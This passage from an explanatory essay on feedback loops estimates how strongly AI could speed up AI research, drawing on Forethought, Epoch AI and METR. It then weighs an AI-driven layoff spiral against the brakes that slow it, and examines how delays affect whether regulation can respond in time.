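- As the quantity grows, does its growth rate rise, hold steady or fall?
- When and where did someone measure the loop's strength, and what would have to stay the same for that figure to hold?

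## Estimating the strength of the loop in which AI speeds up AI research

In the modern version of Good's argument, better AI does more of the work of AI research, which leads to better AI. Researchers have quantified this loop more than most other AI loops. Many estimates hold the supply of chips fixed and look at software alone, which here means algorithms, training data and anything else that makes an AI system better on the same hardware. If software progress can keep accelerating without more chips, it doesn't have to wait for new data centres, and AI could improve enormously within months.

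### What r measures

Researchers estimate the *returns to research*, or r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Software quality has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research, either because they run twice as many copies of an AI or because each copy is better by an equivalent amount.

The research organisation Forethought illustrates this with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers its efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that requires 18. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need 4.5 months to write 18, so progress slows down. If those doublings instead require only three and 4.5 papers, they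 take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

Research gets harder in both versions. In the slow version, each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, more than a doubled workforce can make up for, and r is about 0.6. In the fast version, each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, and r is about 1.7. If each doubling took exactly twice as much work, r would be 1 and every doubling would take two months.

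The general equation has research effort R as a separate quantity:

dS/dt = R^λ S^(1−β)

S is software quality and β is how fast research gets harder. The new number, λ, is how much extra researchers speed up progress. When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. When λ is below 1, it less than doubles the speed because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. In this equation r is λ/β, so it is 1/β when λ is 1.

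Once AI does all the research, R grows in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

dS/dt = S^(1−β+λ)

This is the equation for growth that feeds on itself, with β − λ in place of β. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1.

Researchers can estimate r while people still do the research, by counting how many times software and research effort have each doubled.

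### How Forethought arrived at 1.2

The best data come from image recognition. Epoch AI, a research group, compared growth in the efficiency of image-recognition systems between 2012 and 2022 with growth in the number of researchers, and estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The same method gave estimates both below and above 1 for other kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common type of optimisation problem), 1.6 for AI that learns by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

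In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Forethought starts from the 1.4 and adjusts it to describe a company where AI has taken over all the research and the number of chips no longer grows:

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition data | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | × 1.45 | 4 |
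| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to invent algorithms for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse between now and about 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The adjustments affect the estimate more than the data do. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7, studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and Forethought chose 2. With the same remaining steps, 1.7 gives a final r of 1.0, right at the threshold, and 2.5 gives 1.5, well above it.

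Forethought allows for an error of a factor of three either way, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It spreads the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of it above 1 and produces the "about 60%" chance that progress accelerates after automation. That figure follows from a median slightly above 1 and a wide error range, and Forethought warns against putting much faith in the specific numbers.

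Even an r of 1.2 means only slow acceleration. With Forethought's median values, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before. Forethought also assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its physical limits, so an r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress then slows.

Most of the speed in Forethought's forecast comes from the initial jump when AI research is automated. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, and guesses that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

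This jump largely explains another estimate in the same paper, a chance of about 60% that software alone would compress three years of AI progress into one. Software has accounted for about half of recent progress, so it would have to improve six times as fast as it does today. The initial jump is at least that large in about 60% of Forethought's range, so a loop with r fixed at exactly 1 would give almost the same answer. The value of r matters more for extreme outcomes, such as ten years of progress in one, which Forethought puts at about 20%.

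### Adding the loops through hardware and the economy

AI can also help design better chips, and the wealth it creates can pay for more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine these loops in one model and find that growth accelerates if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

A simple version of their condition follows from the definition of β. Suppose AI becomes 1% more productive, and AI does a share f of the research in some field. Research effort in that field then rises by f%. Over the long run, 1% more effort improves a technology by 1/β%, taking λ as 1, so the field's technology improves by f/β%. Better software and better chips both make AI more productive, so one trip round both loops returns

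f(software)/β(software) + f(hardware)/β(hardware)

This is a gain, measured in percentages. Growth speeds up if the sum is above 1.

Davidson and colleagues use a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the economy as a whole. If AI does all software research and nothing else, the sum is 1/1 = 1. This puts software alone at the threshold, where each improvement makes AI researchers better by just as much as it makes the next improvement harder to find, so progress would continue at a constant rate.

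Hardware has a much lower threshold. With a β of 0.2, AI needs to do only 20% of hardware research for the sum to reach 1. If AI does the same share f of software and hardware research, the sum is f × (1 + 5), which reaches 1 when f is about 17%.

Automation across the whole economy lowers the threshold to 13%. At that level, software and hardware contribute 0.78, and the rest of the economy has to supply the other 0.22. Research in other fields directly supplies only 0.04 of this (0.13/3.1). Most of the remainder must come from the financial feedback loop, in which automation raises output and the extra output funds more research.

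These low thresholds depend heavily on the β for hardware. If that β were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the threshold would be 40% for hardware research alone and 29% for software and hardware together. If the sum were just above 1, growth would accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice at first. Because f measures how much research effort depends on AI, it may still be fairly low for an AI that writes most of a laboratory's code.

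In the main simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The 5% is decisive because it adds 0.05/0.2, or 0.25, for hardware to the 1 that software contributes, which brings the sum to at least 1.25.

It takes years because software cannot accelerate by itself when its β is 1. Its growth rate rises only in proportion to the available computing power. In a simplified model with only software and hardware, if software starts by tripling each year while hardware improves by 35% a year, software progress after three years is only about 2.5 times as fast as at the start. But better software also speeds up hardware research slightly, and the equations reach infinity just before the eighth year. Growing investment in chips would shorten that time.

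### Whether experiments hold the loop back

The most serious objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers need experiments to find out which ideas work, and experiments need computing power. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. At an elasticity of 0, the company needs computing power and employees in a fixed ratio, like taxis and drivers. Above 1, it can replace one with the other quite easily.

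The usual formula is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is the speed of research, K is computing power, L is labour (human or AI), and ρ is 1 − 1/elasticity. The halves mean that the two inputs start out equally important. If computing power stays at 1 and only labour grows, research speeds up by these factors:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
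| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research speed, no matter how many AIs do the research or how clever they are. One estimate for American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research had the same elasticity, unlimited labour would make it only about six times faster, and research would slow down again as ideas got harder to find.

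Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected data on staff numbers, wages, computing power and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 yearly observations. They estimated how the companies' mix of computing power and staff changed as computing became cheaper.

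The two estimates of the elasticity contradict each other. Counting all research computing power gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that if wages doubled relative to computing prices, a company would use six times as much computing per employee. Counting only the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

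The difference comes from model size. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it, as they would if it could replace people. But their largest models grew so quickly that each full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which is what we would expect if they couldn't do without those experiments.

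Software can explode under the first answer if r is above 1, but under the second only if β is negative, meaning that research gets easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion.

The second estimate is less reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they relied on a report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. But the first estimate leaves out model size, which clearly affects how much computing an experiment needs, so the data don't settle the question.

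A simpler calculation assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, as Forethought's model does, and still puts r below 1. Computing power accounts for roughly two-thirds of research spending at a leading AI company. If that share reflects its contribution to research, doubling labour without adding chips increases research effort by only a third as much as doubling both. An r measured while both were growing must therefore be divided by three when only labour grows. This lowers the estimate for image recognition from 1.4 to about 0.5. Forethought made a much smaller correction, multiplying by 0.75. Replacing that step with a division by three lowers its final r from 1.2 to about 0.5.

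Data from OpenAI give a similar estimate. Between 2022 and 2025, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while AI algorithms became roughly three times as efficient each year. Software efficiency therefore doubled 1.6 times for every 1.7 doublings of research effort, which puts r slightly below 1 before the correction and at about 0.3 after it. These figures leave out the academic research that OpenAI also drew on. That research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

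The best reply to this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is that the bottleneck is the number of experiments rather than the number of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs to research then grow as software improves, so there is no reason to divide r by three.

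A critic can respond that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't allow more of them because developers use the freed computing power to build more capable models. Forethought points out that over the past decade the largest models grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments fell, but algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck but weaker evidence against a partial one, because the number of researchers and total computing power grew quickly over the same period and could have hidden its effect.

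Forethought also argues that elasticities estimated from manufacturing are a poor guide. The studies behind them typically compare cases where the ratio of workers to machines differs by about a factor of two, while a software explosion would multiply AI labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. These arguments are good reasons to distrust a ceiling of six, but they don't show that the ceiling is high enough for an explosion.

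Forethought's own guess is that the elasticity lies between 0.83 and 1. The table shows that the exact value would matter little at first. With ten times the labour, research goes 2.8 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.83 and 3.2 times as fast if it is 1. With 1,000 times the labour, research goes three times as fast at the higher value as at the lower one, and the gap keeps widening as labour grows. Forethought concludes that there is a 10–40% chance of software alone increasing effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) by a factor of 100,000 within a year.

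Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether researchers can keep learning what they need from experiments that use a shrinking share of the company's chips. r is probably around 1 or a little higher if they can, and probably well below 1 if they can't.

### What the evidence from 2026 measures

AI has clearly begun to speed up AI research, but a speed-up doesn't imply that r is above 1. Suppose that AI takes over software research at two companies and immediately doubles the speed of progress at each, so that they look the same at first. At the first company, r is 0.7, so each doubling of software takes 35% longer than the last. After two more doublings, progress is only about 10% faster than it was before AI took over. At the second, r is 3, so each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and after two more doublings progress is about five times as fast as it was before AI took over.

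A speed-up that keeps growing doesn't prove that r is above 1 either. Each task that AI takes over from people speeds up research further, whatever r is, until no tasks are left.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

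Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measure, a combined score on many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

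METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but companies also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had good reason to increase their computing power to match. The paper assumes that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles the computing, progress doubles, but the labour alone would have raised it by only 46%. By this estimate, less than half of the acceleration came directly from AI. The extra computing may still be part of a wider loop, since AI's success helped pay for it, but it should not count towards an r for software alone.

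*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This supports the case for a software explosion less than it seems to. If AI has roughly tripled effective research labour, the substitution formula predicts almost the same speed-up whether the elasticity is 0.71 or 1. A serious shortage of computing power could therefore still lie ahead, even if the data show no clear sign of it yet.

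In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on whether the gain is above 1 and stays there. Anthropic's safety threshold doesn't settle that question either, because it is reached when the company observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress, which is a speed-up rather than a gain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for a doubled pace of progress. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it.

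Figures for coding speed are even further from r. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa calculated that this would make researchers about √8, or 2.8, times as productive if they used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else. Kwa found that this result hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, because researchers move their time to whatever has become the bottleneck.

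Kwa's central estimate was a little lower, about 2.5, because AI writes longer code and people use it for things they would not have bothered to write themselves. Some colleagues at METR thought these problems could push the figure below 2. After accounting for computing power, even the full 2.8 makes software research only about 1.8 times as fast (2.8 to the power of 0.55). Overall AI progress speeds up even less, because part of it comes from adding chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that even a fourfold increase in the speed of researchers' work would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast.

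METR's *time horizons* measure the abilities of the models themselves. A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes how METR timed experts on a set of tasks, gave AI agents the same tasks, and found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. With more recent models, the doubling time fell to three or four months. METR has since reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and have become harder to measure.

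The shorter doubling time shows that progress has sped up, but estimating r also requires knowing how much research effort went in. Nobody knows how much more research an AI can do when it can handle tasks twice as long, so a doubled horizon can't be treated as a doubling of software in Forethought's sense. A single good idea could also have caused the speedup. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and traced this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

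### Experiments that would settle r

More data of the same kind won't help much, because staff, computing power and AI assistance have all grown together. Experiments could separate them.

A company could randomly assign similar research teams to receive four times the computing power, four times the AI labour, both or neither. If the extra AI labour helps teams with small computing budgets about as much as teams with large ones, experiments are not yet much of a bottleneck. If it helps only the teams with more computing power, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is low. The test would need to include increases of several sizes, because a fourfold increase would not reveal a ceiling that appears only at a thousandfold.

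Researchers could also test improvements discovered on small models on models ten, a hundred and a thousand times larger. If most of the improvements still work, AI researchers can learn from ever smaller experiments, and the main reply to the bottleneck argument holds. If many fail, full-sized experiments remain necessary.

The most direct test would run the loop on a fixed set of chips. In one group, AI agents would improve the software used to train and run AI, and the improved AI would do the next round of research. A second group would do the same research but keep its original agents throughout. Its results would show how quickly research gets harder, and comparing the two groups would show how much the better agents make up for it. If doublings keep getting shorter in the first group, r is above 1 under those conditions. The test would need several rounds because, at Forethought's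 median estimate, each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the last, and noise could easily hide a difference that small.

Estimating this would be difficult. In METR's randomised trial with software developers in early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer. METR's update (2026) reports that developers had probably become faster with AI since then, but the new data were only very weak evidence of how much. Lower pay had changed who took part, and METR could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. Surveying staff is no substitute for measuring their speed. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's survey of its employees provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

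Companies could publish some useful numbers without running any experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that include the share of AI research spending that goes to capital. That share would help show whether dividing r by three is right. The experiments on full-sized models are harder to arrange because only a few companies have enough chips to run them, and Anthropic has already withheld research data, saying it could help other developers move faster.

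## Finding what slows the loop: layoffs that lead to more layoffs

Almost every real feedback loop has some brake on it, so pointing to one does not refute an argument that the loop will run away. How a brake affects the conclusion depends on its kind and strength.

A *steady drain*, such as an income tax, removes the same share of the change on every trip round the loop. If a loop would otherwise return $1.20 for each dollar that goes in, a 25% drain lowers the gain from 1.2 to 0.9, and the total change settles at ten times the first shock. A 10% drain lowers the gain only to 1.08, so the loop still runs away.

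An *opposing response* gets stronger as the problem gets worse. For example, a central bank may keep cutting interest rates as long as unemployment is too high. Such a response can stop a loop whose gain started above 1, and even undo some of the damage, unless it comes too late or reaches its limit.

*Saturation* weakens a loop as it nears a limit. Companies cannot lay off more people than they employ, so a spiral of layoffs must eventually end, but that may be long after the harm is done. If AI could replace 30% of workers, the limit would be 30%, well above the 10.2% unemployment rate in the crisis that CitriniResearch imagines for 2028.

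### The proponents' case

*Seven Feedback Loops*, a paper on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, describes the same spiral as CitriniResearch. The loop closes through "emergency cost-cutting", when companies respond to falling revenue with more AI and fewer people. The paper cites a figure that 40% of employers plan to cut staff because of AI as evidence that the loop is already active. That figure supports only the link from AI to layoffs, and the paper doesn't estimate how strong any of the links are. It also counts 77,999 jobs lost to AI in 2025. Even if all of them were American, that would be about 0.05% of the 160 million workers in the US.

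Futurium's *Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies* also considers the jobs that companies never create. A firm that grows by using AI instead of hiring reduces wage income without laying anyone off, so counts of layoffs would miss part of the effect.

CitriniResearch explains why weaker demand might not stop companies from buying AI. In its example, a company cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs fall by $15 million, so even a company short of money has a reason to make the change.

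### The loop as a multiplier

Suppose workers lose $100 of income. The percentages below are illustrative round numbers, not estimates.

| Step | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost income | 100 |
| Left after benefits and lower taxes replace 40% | 60 |
| Cut in spending, at 80% of what is left | 48 |
| Cut in spending on domestic goods, after 15% falls on imports | 41 |

Domestic companies lose $41 of revenue, so their workers and owners lose $41 of income and cut their own spending. The loop's gain is about 0.41, so the total loss levels off at about 1.7 times the first loss. Layoffs for any other reason would spread in the same way.

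The loop needs another 0.59 to run away, and only the link from lower revenue to more automation could supply it. Companies lose $41 of revenue for every $100 of lost income. In response, they would have to automate away $59 of wages that they would otherwise have kept paying. This amounts to about $1.45 of extra wage cuts for every dollar of lost sales, on top of the income that disappears with the sales.

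### Whether lower revenue leads to more automation

CitriniResearch's budget example shows that falling sales need not stop automation, but it doesn't show that falling sales cause it. If replacing staff saves $15 million, the company can save that money in a good year too. Falling sales would speed up automation only if companies put off profitable automation while business is good, perhaps because layoffs are disruptive and unpopular, and go ahead when they are desperate. This is plausible, but companies would eventually run out of postponed automation, and the pace would then depend mostly on how fast AI improves.

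The formal models of this argument either leave out the link from weaker demand to more automation or reverse it. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, the overall level of demand does not affect how much a firm automates. In a second version of the model, AI produces more than the workers it replaces, and firms automate partly to take customers from one another. Weaker demand makes those customers worth less, so firms automate less.

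Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues (2024), in *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand*, simulated the effect of AI on jobs and consumption in Australia and warned of a "self-reinforcing cycle of recessionary pressures". But they set the growth of automation in advance, so falling consumption in their model never speeds it up. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, assume that firms always automate as much as the technology allows, so a slump can't make them automate more.

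These are assumptions, and real companies may behave differently. In the best-known real case, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. That is evidence that better AI leads to layoffs, but it doesn't help much with the missing 0.59, which would need evidence of companies automating because their sales had fallen.

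### Brakes that the story leaves out

**Prices.** CitriniResearch describes a spiral with "no natural brake". The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replies in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that prices are the brake. When AI makes a service cheaper, customers have money left over for other things. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman likewise expects lower prices to raise real incomes in the rest of the economy, so that people there spend more.

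Occhipinti and colleagues included this brake. They assumed that AI would make many goods cheaper, but not housing, education or insurance. They then raised the yearly growth in capital per worker above its historical 1.8% and compared the results for 2050 with a future in which it stayed there:

| Growth in capital per worker | Fall in income per person | Fall in what people can buy |
|---|---|---|
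| 4% a year | 13% | 7% |
| 7% a year | 26% | 21% |

Cheaper goods made up for about two-fifths of the lost income in the slower case and less than a fifth in the faster one. The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, but they show that cheaper goods can slow the loop without being enough to stop it.

Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that demand from AI companies has also raised some prices over the past two years, and that the increases are now reaching consumer electronics. Even if prices in general did fall, people with mortgages would still owe the same amount out of smaller incomes.

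**Spending out of profits.** The multiplier above leaves out the money that companies save on wages, which becomes someone else's income. In CitriniResearch's example, the company cuts $30 million of wages and spends $15 million more on AI. With the percentages used above, the laid-off workers would reduce domestic spending by about $12 million. If the AI suppliers spent all $15 million at home, on staff, electricity and buildings, total domestic spending would rise. Some of the money would go abroad, since many chips are imported, but the scenario's AI boom would still offset at least some of its collapse in demand.

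Albrecht goes further and treats the predicted collapse as an accounting error, because every dollar of output is a dollar of income to somebody. That is also true in a depression, so it doesn't rule out a collapse. If owners save more than companies want to invest, output falls until saving equals investment.

The strength of the loop therefore depends on how much the owners spend. Imas asks in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* who would buy the extra output if wages collapsed, and Lichtenberg (2026) describes Imas's concern that the owners might already have everything they want. With Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative numbers, owners would have to spend half of the money saved on wages to make up for the lost demand. In the multiplier above, they would have to spend 41% of it domestically. Spending even 20% would make runaway much harder, because each dollar moved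 from wages to profits would then reduce demand by 21 cents instead of 41. Runaway would then require companies to automate away about $2.85 of wages for every dollar of lost sales, up from $1.45.

The owners of AI might not keep the gains. In *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen objects to assuming that "the machines" receive all the surplus and wants such assumptions spelt out. If AI companies compete hard on price, for example, much of the gain goes to their customers.

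Spending by the wealthy may also be unreliable. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute argues that rising share prices have supported American spending more than building AI infrastructure has, and that AI-driven spending is fragile. A stock market crash could therefore leave spending by the wealthy much less able to slow the loop.

**Lower wages.** When many people are looking for work, pay falls and employers save less by replacing workers. This slows layoffs without protecting incomes. CitriniResearch describes a product manager who loses a $180,000 job and then earns $45,000 as an Uber driver. This person still counts as employed but earns three-quarters less. A test of the spending loop should therefore measure lost income as well as lost jobs.

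**Interest rates.** Fornaro and Wolf show how much can depend on the central bank. In their example, automation raises the owners' share of national income from 40% to 43% and the economy's potential output by 10%. If the central bank holds the real interest rate fixed, the owners' total income ends up where it started. Suppose national income was 100 at first. The owners still receive 40, but that is now 43% of the total, so national income falls to 93 and workers' income falls from 60 to 53. This would be a severe slump, with output staying 7% lower, but output would not keep falling. If the central bank instead adjusts interest rates to keep everyone employed, output eventually rises by the full 10%.

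The central bank can counter this loop, but only within limits. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages. Since employers rarely cut pay in dollars, prices have to rise instead, and the central bank has to accept some inflation in the early years. It also cannot cut interest rates far below zero.

In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economist Noah Smith thinks AI probably won't crash the economy, and that if it does, "we know how to deal with it". CitriniResearch had already argued that an AI agent can do the product manager's work for $200 a month whatever the interest rate. But to stop the spiral, a central bank only needs to keep total spending high enough that other companies don't lose sales and lay off their own staff, even if the product manager's job is lost.

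### Whether AI could weaken the brakes

The proponents' better reply is that the loop weakens the forces that would slow it. Governments raise much of their money from taxes on wages. In CitriniResearch's scenario, federal revenue falls 12% below forecasts just as more people need support. Also in the scenario, many of the unemployed never return to comparable work, although unemployment benefits are designed for people who will. Futurium calls this the redistribution paradox and recommends building up a public fund before the tax base shrinks.

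The multiplier shows how much this could matter:

| Share of lost income that benefits and lower taxes replace | Gain | Final loss, as a multiple of the first | Still missing for runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.41 | 1.7 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 0% | 0.68 | 3.1 | 0.32 |

Losing this brake completely would nearly double the damage. That would not cause runaway by itself, but the link from revenue to automation would need to contribute only about half as much for runaway to occur.

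People who lose income pay less tax, which is part of how the government replaces the 40%, so a fall in tax revenue does not mean that the brake has failed. It fails if the government then makes up for the lost revenue by raising other taxes or cutting spending. CitriniResearch accepts that the United States would not default, because it prints the currency it borrows in. Euro-area countries and American states cannot print their own currency, so the argument is stronger for them. Governments could also tax profits more heavily, although companies can move profits abroad more easily than most workers can move their wages.

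Fornaro and Wolf's model also partly supports the proponents' argument on interest rates. Once the initial wave of investment ends, workers' smaller share of income holds down consumption, and the interest rate needed for full employment falls. If that rate falls below zero, the central bank can no longer match it, and rate cuts reach their limit as a way to slow the loop.

### Testing the spiral

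By early March 2026, Smith could detect no negative effect of AI on the American job market, which was about as strong as it had ever been. This is good evidence that the first shock was still small, but weak evidence about the loop's gain, because it is hard to tell how much a loop amplifies shocks when it has barely received one. Futurium cites a 13% fall in employment since 2022 among entry-level workers in fields exposed to AI, but Smith doubts that AI was taking new graduates' jobs. Even if it was, the fall would again be evidence only about the link from AI to layoffs.

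Futurium proposes tracking the share of national income that goes to wages, household debt relative to income, and how tax revenue responds to changes in national income. These measures would show income moving away from workers and strain on whatever slows the loop, but not whether layoffs lead to more layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, since technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. They suggest starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. Falling profits there would support their claim that firms are destroying demand for one another's products, which is a weaker claim than that the loop is running away.

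Researchers could test the missing link directly by comparing companies that have similar staff and access to the same AI, but whose sales fell by different amounts for unrelated reasons. For example, a recession might hit a country that only some of them export to. If the companies that lost more sales did not automate more, the link would be absent. If they did, researchers could calculate how much the companies cut wages per dollar of lost sales, and compare the result with the $1.45 or $2.85 that runaway would require.

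In towns with many AI layoffs, researchers could measure each year how far local spending falls and what share of their lost income laid-off workers recover through benefits and lower taxes. If that share dropped from 40% towards 20%, the proponents would be right that taxes and benefits were doing less to slow the loop, even if national unemployment had barely moved.

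## Adding delays: whether oversight can respond in time

An opposing response can stop a loop only if it arrives in time. For AI risk, many people count on regulation to be that response. After an AI system causes harm, the public gets angry and governments tighten the rules. This balancing loop has a delay of months or years, and the loop it has to control may be much faster.

### Delay slows a reinforcing loop

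In the epidemic described earlier, a sick person infects 0.3 people a day for an average of five days, so each case leads to 1.5 more. If newly infected people can pass the disease on at once, the number of infectious people, S, doubles every 6.9 days. Suppose instead that they become infectious only after five days. Then

dS/dt = 0.3·S(t−5) − 0.2·S(t)

where S(t−5) is the number of infectious people five days ago. That number now doubles about every 16 days, but the outbreak still grows because each person still infects 1.5 others. A longer delay would slow it further without stopping it. At the threshold for growth, S stays constant, so its value five days ago equals its value today and the delay drops out of the equation.

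The time between one infection and the next affects how fast an epidemic grows, but not whether it grows. Bouros, Thompson and colleagues (2025) showed in *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* that this remains true when groups differ in how many people they meet and how quickly they infect them.

Slower growth can still make a dangerous loop controllable, as the late neutrons did in the Chicago reactor. CANDU Fundamentals' *Changes In Reactor Power With Time* (2004), a training text for a Canadian reactor design, shows how much difference they make. Most neutrons cause the next round of fission within about 0.001 seconds, but 0.65% take about 13 seconds, which raises the average to 0.085 seconds. If each round produces 0.05% more neutrons than the last, power climbs from 60% to 99% of its maximum in about 100 seconds. Without the late neutrons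 it would take one second, about as long as an emergency shutdown system needs to act.

Delayed neutrons slow a chain reaction only up to a limit. In a steady reactor, 99.35 of every 100 neutrons come out promptly, which is slightly too few to sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. If each round produces more than about 0.65% extra neutrons, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, and the delayed ones no longer slow its growth. At Chernobyl, power rose from a low level to an estimated 100 times the reactor's maximum in less than two seconds.

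The loop in which AI speeds up AI research may have a similar limit. Building data centres takes years, which slows the loop as long as progress depends on new chips. This delay offers much less protection if r is above 1 for software alone.

### Delay can destabilise a balancing loop

The simplest balancing loop with a delay is

dx/dt = −k·x(t−τ)

Here x is the error (for example, how many degrees too warm a room is), k is the strength of the correction, and τ is the delay. The system responds to the error as it was a time τ ago, which may differ from the current error.

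Suppose a heating and cooling system changes the temperature by half a degree an hour for each degree of error:

| Delay | kτ | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.25 | returns smoothly to the target |
| 2 hours | 1 | overshoots, with each swing about half the size of the last |
| 4 hours | 2 | swings ever more widely, each swing about 38% larger than the last |

*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) gives the boundaries between these behaviours. The return is smooth if kτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37). Above that the error oscillates, and above π/2 (about 1.57) the oscillations grow.

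*On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (2014) derives both boundaries in a few lines. The derivation of the lower one starts from a smooth return, which has the form x = e^(−st). Putting this into the equation gives k = s·e^(−sτ). The right-hand side is at most 1/(eτ) for any s, so a smooth return is impossible if kτ is above 1/e.

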